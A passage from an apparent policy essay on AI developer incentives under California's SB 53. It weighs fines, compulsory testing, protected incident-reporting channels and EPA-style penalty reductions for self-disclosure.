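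With a $1 million fine: 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $100,000

With a $300 million fine: 0.2 × 0.5 × $300 million = $30 million

The larger fine makes honesty cheaper than concealment, but not testing at all would cost nothing. So the objection is right about a law that only punishes false reports, and it gets stronger as the fines rise. (The example leaves out the company's other reasons to test, such as avoiding a disaster.)

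The most direct response is to make testing compulsory. The EU does this, so it can also fine developers for failing to evaluate a model. American states mostly let each developer decide what to test, then hold it to its own framework. This gives a cautious company a reason to promise fewer specific tests, because it can be fined for skipping any test it promises. A short list of compulsory tests for all large developers would remove that incentive, though regulators would have to update the list often.

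Protected channels can also make people more willing to report failures in writing. Exempting incident reports from public records requests lets a company describe a failure to the state without revealing the details to competitors and plaintiffs. But SB 53 doesn't stop the attorney general from using such a report against the company that filed it. NASA's system for pilots offers more protection, because the people who collect the reports can't punish anyone.

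A third reply is to reduce penalties for companies that report their own violations. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it within 21 days and fixes it. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules. The company must also report before the agency or someone else would have found the violation, which keeps companies from waiting until they are about to be caught. SB 53 lets developers amend incident reports and ties fines to the severity of the violation, but it doesn't guarantee a lower fine for prompt disclosure. Such a reduction would be worth little while the maximum fine is $1 million.
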